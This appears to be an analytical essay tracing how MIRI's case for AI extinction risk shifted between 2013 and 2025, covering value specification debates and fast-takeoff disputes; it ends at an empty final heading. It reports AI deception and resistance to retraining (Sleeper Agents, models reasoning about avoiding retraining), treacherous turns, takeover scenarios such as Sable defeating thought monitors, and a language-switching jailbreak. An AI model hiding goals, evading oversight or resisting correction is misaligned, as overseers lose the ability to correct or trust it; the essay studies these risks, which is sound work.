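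MIRI offered some experimental support that was not available in 2022. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiments of January 2024, a model trained with secret instructions hid them during evaluation and reasoned, though not very competently, about when to lie. Because the researchers planted the instructions deliberately, the experiments show that a model can hide instructions from evaluators, but not that ordinary training would produce this behavior.

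MIRI also divided the problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means choosing the right goal for an AI, which is hard because human values are so complex. Inner alignment means getting any particular goal into the AI at all, which MIRI called "the more fundamental issue". It compared outer alignment to the stories that warn people to be careful what they wish for, and wrote that developers are nowhere near being able to make a wish. In "Five theses" (2013), Yudkowsky had used such a wish, "make people happy", to illustrate complexity of value.

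### Matching the premises

| Thesis of 2013 | 2022 list | 2025 book and supplement | *The Problem* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | narrowed to fast gains by any route | made optional; people lose to Sable before it happens | kept as one reason AI will quickly pass the human level |
| Orthogonality | assumed without argument | kept; named only in the supplement | kept, mostly without argument |
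| Instrumental convergence | assumed, then used against corrigibility | kept and argued | kept and argued |
| Complexity of value | narrowed to one of two approaches | made optional | made optional, as part of outer alignment |
| Fragility of value | made optional; any survivors count as success | kept in a smaller role | kept in a smaller role |

The later texts all add the claim that alignment must work on the first critical try and the argument that training doesn't instil the goal it rewards. They also discuss at length how hard it is to see inside a neural network, a problem "Five theses" doesn't mention. Two parts of the older post have almost disappeared. The problem of keeping an AI's goals stable while it modifies itself has no item of its own in the 2022 list, and nobody at MIRI now proposes to have the first superintelligence work out what humanity would want and then do it.

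These texts go further than the test for a refinement allows. In "Five theses", complexity of value was essential because it explained why an AI's goals would leave people out. In the later texts, the evolutionary argument explains this instead, and it would still apply if human values were simple. Compared with Ngo's 2020 report, however, the technical part of the list looks like a refinement with a far more confident conclusion.

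Reviewers noticed continuity more than change. One who agreed with nearly all of the book called it the "final form" of Yudkowsky's way of explaining these ideas to new audiences, and said that regular readers would already know many of the arguments. The Center for AI Safety's *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters* describes the book as a distillation of decades of research by the two authors. Both descriptions are fair to the book's conclusion and general style of argument. But the conclusion now depends on a different premise, and a reader could miss this change even if they recognised every example in the book.

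### How sure was Yudkowsky?

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter contains no probability of extinction. Its title presents AI as both a positive and a negative factor in global risk, and he tried to persuade readers that the outcome depended on what people did. In 2013 he and his colleagues were still arguing that MIRI's work was valuable because it had a "medium" chance of success, and one LessWrong reader asked how they knew the chance was that high.

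By 2022 the tone was very different. Kraus quotes a post from April Fools' Day that year in which Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable" and proposed that humanity try to die with more dignity. Yudkowsky was evasive about how much of it was a joke. But two months later he wrote in the list, with no sign of joking, that people were not on course to reach even "less than certainty" of everyone being killed.

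In 2025 MIRI said its research leadership put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively soon. The book gives no such percentage, and its authors say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by current methods. The reviewer who called it the "final form" wanted to insert "probably". In a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the philosopher William MacAskill insisted that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin, and said he knew of nobody who combined such a low figure with the view that only a worldwide moratorium could reduce it.

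It would be easy to conclude that Yudkowsky became steadily more certain of doom, but the statements are about different things. Let $h$ be the chance that the world halts development in time, and $d$ the chance of extinction if it doesn't. The overall risk is then

$$(1-h)\,d.$$

With an invented $d$ of 0.95, a 2% chance of a halt ($h$) gives a risk of about 0.93, and a 40% chance gives 0.57. In April 2022 Yudkowsky discussed the overall risk and treated a halt as hopeless. In 2025 he and Soares mostly discussed $d$, which they put close to 1, while urging readers to raise $h$. His view of $d$ may not have changed between 2022 and 2025. The larger change in $d$ came before 2022, and neither the list nor the book contains a calculation that explains it.

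### What the authors say about the changes

Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked out the contents of the list without anyone else prompting him, and that for about five years he had been too busy to write them up. That would date the contents to around 2017, after "Five theses" but before Ngo's report. He didn't say which of the earlier theses he now considered less important.

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim about the past in 2023, in response to *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, in which Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI ought to update because language models had turned out to understand human instructions well. Yudkowsky wrote that he had always expected a superintelligence to be good at predicting what people would say, and that the important divide, "as I would now term it", was between prediction and preference. He wished somebody had archived the old conversations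 so that he could prove it. Bensinger called the idea that MIRI's case had relied on AI being bad at language "a weirdly common misunderstanding".

Yudkowsky and Soares make a small, less noticed admission in the book that their view has changed. They recall that MIRI's original message was that superintelligence would be an extremely big deal and that it "might be technically difficult" to make it help people. They now think the difficulty is far beyond anyone's present ability. They also regret some effects of MIRI's early work, such as introducing the founders of DeepMind to their first major funder.

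They have therefore disclosed that their confidence and their recommendations have changed. They have been less clear about how their explanation of why an AI's goals would go wrong has changed. MIRI says plainly that inner alignment is now the more fundamental problem, but it does not mention that its best-known list of premises left inner alignment out and gave complexity of value its own thesis. Someone who read only the 2025 texts could not tell that the order of importance had ever been different.

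## Was the difficulty ever specifying human values?

MIRI treated complexity of value as an essential premise in 2013 and as an optional one by 2025. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, a contributor to LessWrong, compared MIRI writers' statements about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, with their writing from up to sixteen years earlier. He concluded that they were misdescribing their old position. This is the best-documented charge that the AI risk case was implicitly rewritten, because the people he criticised replied at length and both sides quoted the old texts.

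In much of the exchange, people complained that others had misread them. Keeping three tasks separate makes the exchange easier to follow. Suppose a man in a wheelchair has a mother trapped in a burning building, and he owns a robot that could go in.

The robot can predict his values if it can work out what he would think of each possible result. For example, it would know that he wants her alive and unhurt, would accept losing the family dog, and would be horrified if it threw her out of a window. He has specified his values if he has a usable statement of them, such as a program that takes a description of any result and returns a score he can read and check. The robot acts on his values if it chooses its plans by that score, including when nobody is watching.

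Predicting or specifying what people want doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Con artists can predict very well what their victims want and still not give it to them. A dishonest executor can ignore a will that sets out somebody's wishes in full.

### The Outcome Pump

The burning building comes from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In his version the man has an Outcome Pump instead of a robot. The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time repeatedly until events suit the settings its owner has entered. It has no mind and does not take instructions in English. The man identifies his mother with a photograph and sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. He reaches for an emergency button meant to rule out any future he regrets,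 but a burning beam crushes him before he can press it.

The pump follows a simple rule. If an outcome $o$ would normally have probability $p(o)$, and the pump resets time with probability $r(o)$ whenever $o$ happens, then the chance of ending up with $o$ is proportional to

$$p(o)\,\bigl(1 - r(o)\bigr).$$

In Yudkowsky's example, a pump that resets 99% of the time on heads and 1% of the time on tails changes a fair coin's odds to 99 to 1 in favor of tails.

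The man could forbid explosions, but then his mother might fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky also asked whether it would be acceptable for a dog to die in the rescue, or a convicted murderer, and what should happen if a beam had crushed the mother's foot. People can answer such questions when they come up, but nobody can list all the answers beforehand. He concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A genie would be safe only if it shared all of its owner's criteria, and then the owner wouldn't need to make a wish.

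One reader objected that rescues are far more common than explosions that throw people clear. Suppose a rescue has a one in a thousand chance of happening and such an explosion has a one in a hundred million chance. The pump would then be more likely to produce the explosion only if its settings favoured it by a factor of more than 100,000. So the danger comes partly from how strongly the settings favour some outcomes over others, and partly from what the wish leaves out. Others replied that the pump would work with the probabilities of physics, which might favour very strange events.

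Either way, the pump always does what its settings reward, and nobody has to make it care about them. The man fails to specify what he wants. Because the pump has no mind, the story doesn't address whether a machine could predict his values.

### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett's reasoning had roughly three steps:

1. MIRI's authors used to present two things as hard: writing down a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and getting an AI to care about maximising that function.
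2. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, in words that people can read, and it generally does what its users intend. People will soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome is good or bad and use the answers as an adequate value function.
3. So value specification is easier than MIRI made it look, and MIRI should expect alignment to be easier than it used to.

He denied several times in the post claiming that MIRI had expected AI to fail to understand human values, and later added a note at the top asking readers not to come away with that idea. He also did not say that GPT-4 cares about people. He distinguished specifying human values from understanding them because an AI could understand them perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent, leaving people with no function to use.

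Most of Barnett's evidence supports the first step. Arbital, a reference site with pages on MIRI's ideas, defined the value identification problem as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" and distinguishing them from other outcomes, and named complexity of value as a central difficulty. On another Arbital page, the author wished for a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns what people truly value, and wrote that this "probably solves the whole problem". As of 2017, according to that page, every formal proposal for such a function had failed immediately. Barnett also cited the first lemma of "Five theses", and a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky explained why alignment is hard through a fable about programmers who tell an AI to produce smiles.

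He took two passages from Soares. In the first, from a paper on value learning, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". The second is from a 2017 talk about the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Later in the talk, Soares said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in correctly connecting the result to the part of the system that chooses actions, so he was talking about both specifying values and acting on them.

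Barnett's most surprising evidence was Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". People often use the title as a slogan for the idea that an AI may know what we want and have other goals. Barnett pointed out that the AI in the essay does care about the utility function its programmers wrote, and maximises it exactly, but doesn't care what they meant. In Bensinger's account, the programmers' imperfect understanding of value continues to cause the AI's behaviour long after the AI understands value better than they did.

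Barnett guessed that specification once looked so hard because MIRI had expected AI to master language only just before it became dangerous. As support, he quoted a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky praised another person's line that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". This is weak evidence, since a reader who looked up the context found that the line was about how soon one ability would follow the other and had nothing to do with alignment. But Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language models so early.

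### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky's first reply was mostly about prediction. He insisted that he had always expected superintelligences to predict people well, and he compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Complexity mattered, he wrote, because getting anything into an AI's preferences is difficult, and getting something complicated into them is more difficult and more dangerous. He said MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about an AI's preferences and not its predictions, though he granted that nobody had phrased the old explanations with something like GPT-4 in mind. Barnett answered that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was denying.

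Soares addressed the question more directly. Before Barnett's post, he had written that he had long thought the largest part of alignment was pointing a powerful mind at anything at all. He now added that ordinary people can't directly name what is worth optimising for, at least not in a form safe to give to a superintelligence. He thought careful people could do it indirectly, for example by telling the AI to work out what they would want on reflection. If that works, he didn't think learning values was all that hard. He said he had generally brought up the fragility of values to show that there was a problem at all, because it was the easiest first step for most audiences.

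Bensinger went through the old quotations. He noted that in the fable about smiles, the AI talks with its programmers in English and realises that they wouldn't approve of its plans, so poor understanding can't be the problem. He said the cauldron was meant to show that even a small task is hard to turn into a goal that is safe to maximise. He also asked what people would gain from asking an AI about human values when they could already ask a human. Barnett saw much more value in having the function on a computer.

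Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* is the best source for MIRI's side, though its wording varies between versions. In an early abstract, Soares wrote that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", but that the formal specification might fit human intentions poorly. The abstract that Bensinger quoted makes a different point, that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Bensinger also quoted the paper's example of an AI meant to make diamonds. Its programmers teach it to recognise carbon atoms in its model of the world. It then learns nuclear physics and builds a new model out of protons, neutrons and electrons. The new model gives better predictions, but the AI may no longer find any carbon atoms in it, in which case its goal no longer refers to anything. Soares concluded that making correct choices can't be reduced to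 making accurate predictions.

Bensinger and Barnett both quoted the same passage of MIRI's technical agenda. The agenda first warns that even a reliably designed AI could do harm, for example by kidnapping test subjects to cure cancer. It then explains that an AI smart enough to figure out its makers' goals might still not pursue them, just as people who understand evolution still use contraception. Bensinger's quotation ends there, but Barnett's continues into the next paragraph, which begins with "However" and describes writing out the operators' full intentions in a machine-readable format as "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". The agenda adds that a system might learn such intentions from data, as it learns to recognise cats. It therefore treated getting an AI to act on its makers' goals as a separate problem and specifying those goals by hand as close to hopeless,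 but it had already proposed learning from data, the general method by which GPT-4 later improved on specification by hand.

Bensinger conceded that the phrase "value specification" was confusingly vague. He said MIRI had reluctantly adopted it in 2014 for whatever part of alignment would remain if people could already get an AI to maximise diamonds reliably, a part he remembered thinking of as "smallish but nontrivial". He also mostly accepted Barnett's reading of "The genie knows", which Bensinger had written before he worked at MIRI. He now found it odd that he had assumed anybody could give an AI a handwritten utility function.

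Barnett explained that he meant a function people could consult, and Bensinger replied that he didn't think MIRI had ever considered this an important part of the problem. Barnett pointed to the Arbital page, according to which such a function "probably solves the whole problem". The two are hard to reconcile unless the function has to be close to perfect, which Barnett mentioned as a possible resolution.

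### How much would a usable statement help?

Barnett set his standard at the moral judgement of an ordinary person. He argued that Yudkowsky set the same standard in the 2007 essay, citing the phrase "all the judgments you would make". That is a fair reading of the sentence, but a few lines later Yudkowsky considered more intelligent genies, which would find plans that no human would think of. A judge that can handle everyday questions may not be good enough to evaluate those plans.

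Suppose, for example, that a scoring program wrongly gives top marks to one disastrous plan in a million. Somebody who considers a thousand plans has about a 0.1% chance of meeting one. For a machine that searches ten million, the chance of meeting at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^7} \approx 0.99995,$$

and since the machine is looking for the highest score, it may well choose that plan. Soares's remark about the right form for a superintelligence seems to be about this kind of failure. It doesn't refute Barnett, who claimed only that the problem had become easier, but it does limit how much easier.

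Barnett's case for updating on alignment as a whole relied on a further argument, which he gave under the 2007 essay in October 2024. He argued that it is hard to make an AI care about human values directly if they are complex, but that if people have a program that rates outcomes well, the AI only has to care about the program's output, and "this program" is simple to refer to. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly. If the function is a person pressing a button, the AI may find that drugging the person works as well as pleasing them. Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors could stay in control, partly because checking an answer is usually easier than producing one.

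One commenter illustrated the difficulty with laboratory-grown meat. If scientists learned exactly which 500 gene variants a cell needs to grow into good meat, they could name the target in a few words, but the cells still wouldn't have those variants if the scientists couldn't edit genomes. Another commenter thought this comparison was out of date, since researchers now have several plausible ideas for using a model's knowledge to direct its behavior.

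A more technical objection concerns how training chooses among goals. Assume that it favours goals that take few extra bits to describe once the AI has a good model of the world. If an unintended goal takes 30 bits and the intended one takes 40, the odds against the intended goal are

$$2^{40-30} \approx 1{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

A better model might shorten the descriptions of both the intended goal and a rival goal by 20 bits, but the odds between them would stay the same. On this view, Barnett's evidence is relevant only if the intended goal has become easier to describe relative to its rivals. Nobody in the exchange measured whether it has, and the assumption about training is uncertain.

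### The note of May 2024

In early 2024 Yudkowsky gave a fuller account of his 2007 essay, writing that it was about how much information has to get into a system's preferences before the system can safely be very powerful. He used 13,333 bits as a stand-in for an amount he couldn't estimate. He said the essay's point would hold even if putting them in were as easy as having people type 13,333 yes-or-no answers. The difficulty of making a superintelligence care was part of a larger argument he had presented elsewhere.

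Readers replied that language models already do more than predict, since they largely try to give users what they ask for. But a model can understand a request and still not carry it out. The writer Gwern had asked ChatGPT every week for about a year to write a poem that didn't rhyme, and it nearly always rhymed, although it could identify the rhyming words when asked. An older model without the same training wrote unrhymed poems easily. By late 2024, Gwern reported, ChatGPT was succeeding nearly half the time.

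In a note added above the essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all", and that he would have used an AI in it if he had been writing about what AIs can't do. He said his point was the algorithmic complexity of human values, which affects how much people need to get an AI to want.

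One reader answered that the essay is plainly a parable about AI. Yudkowsky had often used parables, LessWrong files the essay under "Parables & Fables", and the essay discusses intelligent genies, which would make little sense if it were only about a mindless pump. This reader sympathised with the complaint about misinterpretation, which is common with parables, but not with the claim that the essay isn't about AI. Someone else defended the note because a device without intelligence is a good way to discuss a task separately from any machine that might carry it out.

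The note is accurate about the pump and about predicting, but it doesn't answer Barnett's argument, which was about specifying. Barnett couldn't tell whether the note was addressed to him. In October he said that the essay portrayed what people now call outer alignment, meaning the choice of the right goal. Yudkowsky objected that somebody else had invented the term years later. Applying a later term to an earlier essay is the sort of anachronism Skinner warned about, but Barnett replied that he was using the term only to describe the problem. Yudkowsky's own summary in the same exchange, that "crisp physical predicates" won't work "to say what you want", doesn't look very different from Barnett's.

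### What happened afterwards

About a year after his post, Barnett wrote that he stood by its content but had been "too careless" with his language, and that readers had predictably misunderstood him. He also regretted adopting MIRI's framing of the problem. He restated his point, saying he thought many people on LessWrong around 2015 had expected designers to give an AI a specific goal, which it would follow rigidly even if the goal was slightly wrong. Language models instead generally do what their users mean.

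This version is clearer, but it is a different charge. It concerns how AI behaves and what, in his opinion, a community believed, rather than whether people can obtain a statement of their values. Another reviewer of the post also described a change "we" had made. This reviewer wrote that in 2007 people thought it would be impossible to extract even approximate human values safely into a convenient format, and that by 2023 a language model could do it. The reviewer suspected that people in middle age find it hard to notice that they have changed their minds.

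In early 2024 Barnett had asked Yudkowsky which observations would count against his theory, since its predictions might apply only to AI far more capable than GPT-4, and suggested two. One was a model that matched a very able human at long computer tasks and still carried out instructions as intended and let people switch it off. The other was AI that had spread through the economy and sped up science, with humanity still alive afterwards. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made the same complaint in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), their November response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They chose the book partly because they could find no standard argument to respond to.

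People still refer to the old essay. In January 2025, a LessWrong user asked in a post's title whether the "hidden complexity of wishes problem" had been solved, and in May 2026 another post, "Constitutional AI Alignment", linked to the essay.

### Comparing the passages

Barnett made a claim about what MIRI had said in public, so the right comparison is with what its authors published, mainly up to 2017. One commenter observed that he was really addressing MIRI's position in 2016 and 2017, and used the older essays mostly as indirect evidence of it.

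| Text | Predicting values | Specifying values | Acting on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2007 essay | not addressed | hard | assumed |
| "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013) | easy for a superintelligence | hard | assumed, once the function is written |
| Soares's value learning paper | possible, but not enough | hard | needs separate work |
| The cauldron talk (2017) | not at issue | hard | needs separate work |
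| MIRI's technical agenda (2017) | possible, but not enough | nearly hopeless by hand, perhaps possible by learning | needs separate work |
| Yudkowsky's 2022 list | assumed | out of reach on a first try | the main difficulty |
| MIRI's replies to Barnett (2023) | easy for a superintelligence | a smaller part | most of the problem |

All of these texts up to 2017 treat specifying human values as hard, and the two earliest assume that an AI will act on whatever function it has. None of the texts, early or late, treats predicting human values as the obstacle.

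That assumption probably explains much of the disagreement. If programmers write a utility function and the machine maximises it, then writing the function also sets the machine's preferences. Someone worried in 2007 about getting human values into an AI's preferences therefore didn't need to say whether the hard part was stating the values or installing them. With a trained neural network these are separate tasks, since people may have a good statement of their values but no reliable way to make the network pursue it. So Yudkowsky can sincerely remember that he was always talking about preferences, and Barnett can correctly read the same essays as being about specification.

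The authors' testimony about what they meant is stronger on predicting human values, where passages written long before GPT-4 confirm it, than on how much of the problem they thought lay in specifying them. Bensinger's description of specification as a "smallish" part of the problem is a 2023 recollection about a choice made in 2014. The diamond example in Soares's paper suggests that MIRI was already worried about installing even a simple goal, but the talks and the Arbital pages give specification much more prominence than Bensinger's description suggests.

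Readers took away a different lesson. In what seem to be older comments under the 2007 essay, one person wrote that its lessons about genies "are supposed to be applied to artificial intelligences". Another thought the moral was that specifying anything unambiguously is incredibly hard. When someone proposed a genie that can't hurt anybody, a third asked to see "hurt" written in an existing programming language. These readers understood the essay reasonably well, and Soares's explanation of why he started with the fragility of values suggests why many people would remember that part best. Some later readers went further and concluded that MIRI had expected AI to lack common sense, a reading that Barnett himself called a straw man.

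The term "value specification" added to the confusion because people defined it differently. In a discussion of *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*, a participant wrote that the question had never been whether a sufficiently intelligent AI could understand our values, but whether we could specify them as its goals, so that it comes to share them. On that definition, specifying values includes getting the AI to act on them, so GPT-4's good answers prove little, though they prove a lot on Barnett's definition.

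The record supports Barnett's claim that MIRI presented the lack of a usable statement of human values as a serious obstacle, and used complexity of value to explain it. It also supports a limited charge of implicit rewriting. By 2023, MIRI's authors treated an essential premise of "Five theses" as a smaller part of the problem. They described this as their long-held view, without saying that their best-known texts had given a different impression.

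The record doesn't support the more popular charge that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people, then invented the problem of getting AI to care once GPT-4 had proved it wrong. The contraception example was in the technical agenda by 2017, and Yudkowsky made the evolutionary argument central to his June 2022 list, nine months before GPT-4 came out. Earlier language models could have influenced him, since one reviewer recalled that many people had already changed their views because of GPT-3, but he didn't cite those models as a reason.

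## Did the case ever depend on a sudden jump in capability?

People who argue about whether the AI risk case needs a "fast takeoff" often have different claims in mind, much as Barnett and MIRI did with "value specification". Takeoff is the usual word for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The word covers at least four claims:

- An intelligence explosion: Good's feedback loop, in which AI builds better AI.
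- Fast progress: AI improves a great deal each month or year, whatever the cause.
- A discontinuity: one system is far more capable than the best one before it, and nobody ever built the systems in between.
- A single AI taking control: one system, perhaps with many copies, gets far enough ahead of every rival to impose its goals.

Progress can be very fast without being discontinuous. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. As *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR's revised estimate for recent models is that this length doubles about every three and a half months. Over a year it grows by a factor of

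$$2^{12/3.5} \approx 11.$$

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every month, and each one can handle tasks only $2^{1/3.5} \approx 1.2$ times as long as its predecessor could. If January's model can handle one-hour tasks, February's can handle tasks of about 73 minutes, and the following January's can handle eleven-hour tasks. If the developer kept all the models secret until the end of the year, the public would see a sudden jump, while someone who had tested every model would have seen smooth progress.

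Fast progress can also put one AI far ahead without any jump. If the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles every seven months (METR's older estimate), a company three months behind the leader has models that handle tasks about 74% as long as the leader's. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the figure is 55%, and with two weeks it is about 1%.

### What *Superintelligence* used the jump for

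In his 2019 essay *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, based on work he had done at the Future of Humanity Institute, Tom Adamczewski argued that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* focused on alignment and assumed that superintelligence would probably arrive through a discontinuous jump. He argued that the book's conclusion, a likely existential catastrophe, depended on both.

On his reading, three steps in the book depend on the jump. One AI can gain a decisive strategic advantage only if it is far ahead of all the others, which is unlikely if its rivals are always close behind. People can't solve alignment by trial and error if the first serious failure comes from a system already too strong to correct. And a treacherous turn is more likely to succeed if no weaker AI has already tried one and failed. One reader of the essay explained that with gradual progress, we would presumably see less capable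 AIs fail to hide their goals, or try and fail to deceive us.

Bostrom mostly wrote about duration. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or longer. He also discussed at length what might happen if many AIs competed. So "discontinuity" is partly Adamczewski's word for what Bostrom described as speed. A takeoff lasting several months could be continuous and still leave one project well ahead. This only slightly weakens Adamczewski's reading, because trial and error requires time as well as intermediate systems, and a takeoff of a few days would leave very little time.

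Meanwhile, Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace no longer assumed a sudden jump in capability, but they kept the concern about alignment. They argued that if people hand much of the economy to AIs with other values, human values will eventually lose their influence, even if the AIs arrive gradually. The same reader noticed that a decisive advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best, while Christiano and Grace's argument only needs a gap between AIs and people.

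Adamczewski thought this change had drawbacks, because the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and Christiano and Grace seemed agnostic about whether the harm they described would count as an existential risk. He found other arguments that don't crucially rely on a jump, about misuse, war between great powers and competition that erodes what people value, but wrote that the harms involved were rarely existential in scale.

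Some readers thought he had drawn the distinctions too sharply. One suspected that many people who worried about a jump thought it less than 50% likely but still worth preparing for. Another described a slow route to disaster, in which AI accidents worsen over decades and people disagree bitterly about the political response. Some countries ban AI while others speed up, until one accident is fatal. This reader was fairly confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough, but less confident the shorter the takeoff.

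### Garfinkel's objection

Ben Garfinkel, also of the Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the classic arguments more broadly in a 2020 podcast interview. He accepted the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence as people usually state them, but thought they fell far short of establishing a high risk. He complained that many presentations had treated them as almost enough.

He thought sudden growth was a different kind of problem, because the premise might be false. Yudkowsky and Hanson both began their debate expecting progress to become much faster. They disagreed about how sudden and extreme the change would be, and whether it would happen in one place. If Hanson was right, the classic arguments contain a mistaken premise as well as some gaps.

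A reader replied that people had taken a sound abstract argument too literally. In the reader's view, the argument shows that sufficiently capable AI would eventually make progress very fast, but people pictured this happening suddenly inside one machine. The older theses were, on this view, a vague first sketch, as is common in a young science, and later authors filled it in. Garfinkel agreed that the old and new arguments share an intuitive core, roughly that AI systems more powerful than we are, with goals that diverge from ours, would be bad, and that subtle but important divergences may be hard to rule out. He didn't consider a sudden jump in capability part of this core, and he wasn't sure that anyone could turn the core into a rigorous argument that works.

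The reply plausibly describes how the thinking developed, but it doesn't restore the old conclusion. The core describes what to worry about but gives almost no indication of how likely it is. Bostrom's sudden jump in capability helped make the case that it was likely, because it explained why people wouldn't be able to make AI safe the way they usually make new technology safe, by fixing their mistakes. An author who drops the jump has to find another explanation for why that wouldn't work.

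### What the four texts ask for

Ngo argued that faster development makes a takeover more likely because people have less time to react, but his argument didn't require a sudden jump. Carlsmith had said in his footnote about drifting arguments that a sudden takeoff wasn't essential. He relied instead on people failing to correct problems, and the modest probability he gave to that is one reason his overall risk estimate is low.

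In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky wrote that fast gains in capability seem likely and could break many of the conditions that safety depends on at about the same time. As evidence, he cited human history, in which our ancestors' behaviour stopped serving genetic fitness in many ways at once, within a period that was very short by evolutionary standards. This item makes the outlook worse, but Yudkowsky does not mention speed in the list's main reason for despair, which is that nobody gets to learn from a failure that kills everyone.

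In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of one AI, Sable, but say they could have told it with thousands of superhuman AIs around the world, all waiting for the right day to change strategy. They write that the many ways the future could go "all lead to the same place". Max Harms, who works at MIRI, quotes this passage in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a reply to the critic who pressed hardest on the question of a sudden jump.

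### Collier's review and Harms's answer

That critic was Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review for the magazine *Asterisk*. Collier, who says she is worried about superintelligence herself, objected that fast takeoff had been a key part of MIRI's earlier story and that the book still relied on it, but gave it only two sentences in the introduction and did not defend it. In the first version of the review, she wrote that an intelligence explosion was "load-bearing for everything that follows".

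Her reason was the book's claim that humanity gets only one shot at aligning superintelligence. She argued that this assumes, without saying so, that today's AIs differ so much from superintelligence that studying them can teach us nothing. She thought that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one shot. She pointed out that AI had been improving along fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but by 2025 it had spent plenty of time there.

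Harms agreed that MIRI had talked about an intelligence explosion since its early days, but denied that the danger depends on one. Harms wrote that catastrophe is still the most likely outcome even if AI improves relatively slowly. To test this, Harms checked each point in another reviewer's summary of the book. The points about what AIs will be like and what they will want didn't seem to depend on how fast AI improves. Only the point about having a single chance seemed like it might.

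Harms added that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately delayed the intelligence explosion in the Sable story until after the takeover, to show that their core argument works without one. Harms also separated some claims that Collier had treated as one, arguing that several AIs could go through an explosion in parallel and that an explosion need not interrupt a predictable trend. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, extrapolates existing trends and arrives at AIs that improve themselves and kill everyone.

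Harms argued that people get only one shot at superintelligence, comparing it to an asteroid that astronomers have just spotted. Everything engineers already know about spacecraft is useful, but they still get one attempt, because a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible. Harms then tried to give the best version of Collier's argument, which was that gradual progress might let people practise on weaker AIs, as a video game player fights easy enemies to prepare for the final one. Harms saw some truth in this and thought practice would help, but only as practice on a related and probably easier problem, because an AI that tries to take over the world and fails doesn't give anyone experience with one that could succeed.

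### What Collier withdrew and what she kept

Collier replied in the comments that she had drafted finer distinctions between an intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and a radical discontinuity, but then used the most extreme formulation, which she now agreed was inaccurate. The review now says "fast takeoff" where it used to say "intelligence explosion". It also reports that Yudkowsky, responding to the earlier version, said his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff either, though Collier disagrees.

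She still defended her claim that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. In the book's story, Sable's developers leave the AI to think overnight, and by the end it has found a way around restrictions that held its predecessors. Yudkowsky and Soares also set out to show that current methods will fail, which is much harder than showing that they might. She would have accepted a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. She thought there was a strong argument that we might be fine if progress was gradual, but not that we definitely would be.

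She also thought Harms's definition contained a hidden assumption. If "it" means a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, then it can take over the world by definition. But no level of intelligence guarantees success, because success also depends on what the world is like. The biologists she had asked were extremely sceptical that an AI could do the bioengineering in such stories without many slow real-world experiments. She expected a wide range of ability levels at which AIs outperform human experts but still can't overthrow humanity. What happens in that range depends on how people respond, with AIs of their own.

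Others in the thread questioned her reading of Sable. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares say Sable's thoughts aren't really unprecedented, since researchers had caught models in 2024 reasoning about how to avoid retraining. Sable gets its extra ability from three technical advances, which the commenter thought were about as large as those behind a real new generation of models. The book gives an everyday example of how safeguards fail. Companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but in 2024 users could still get the recipes by asking in Portuguese.

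Another commenter thought a corrected version of her point was still right. At one stage Sable suddenly becomes more capable by thinking in a new way, which also defeats the tools its developers use to monitor its thoughts. But the commenter added that the story could nearly as easily have included an update that scrambled the AI's reasoning without making it more capable, or a company that relaxed its safeguards as a test and left them relaxed because the AI behaved well. I find this the most useful exchange in the thread because it distinguishes a sudden change in capability from a sudden loss of people's ability to monitor the AI.

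Collier answered that the book makes a stronger claim than the one about past failures. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "deep capabilities" will eventually defeat the "shallow tricks" that restrain an AI. She took this to mean that no method of control can work beyond some threshold, and called it a decision about how to use adjectives. She saw no reason to expect superhuman technical skill, long-term planning and a desire for power to arrive together.

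### What having one try implies

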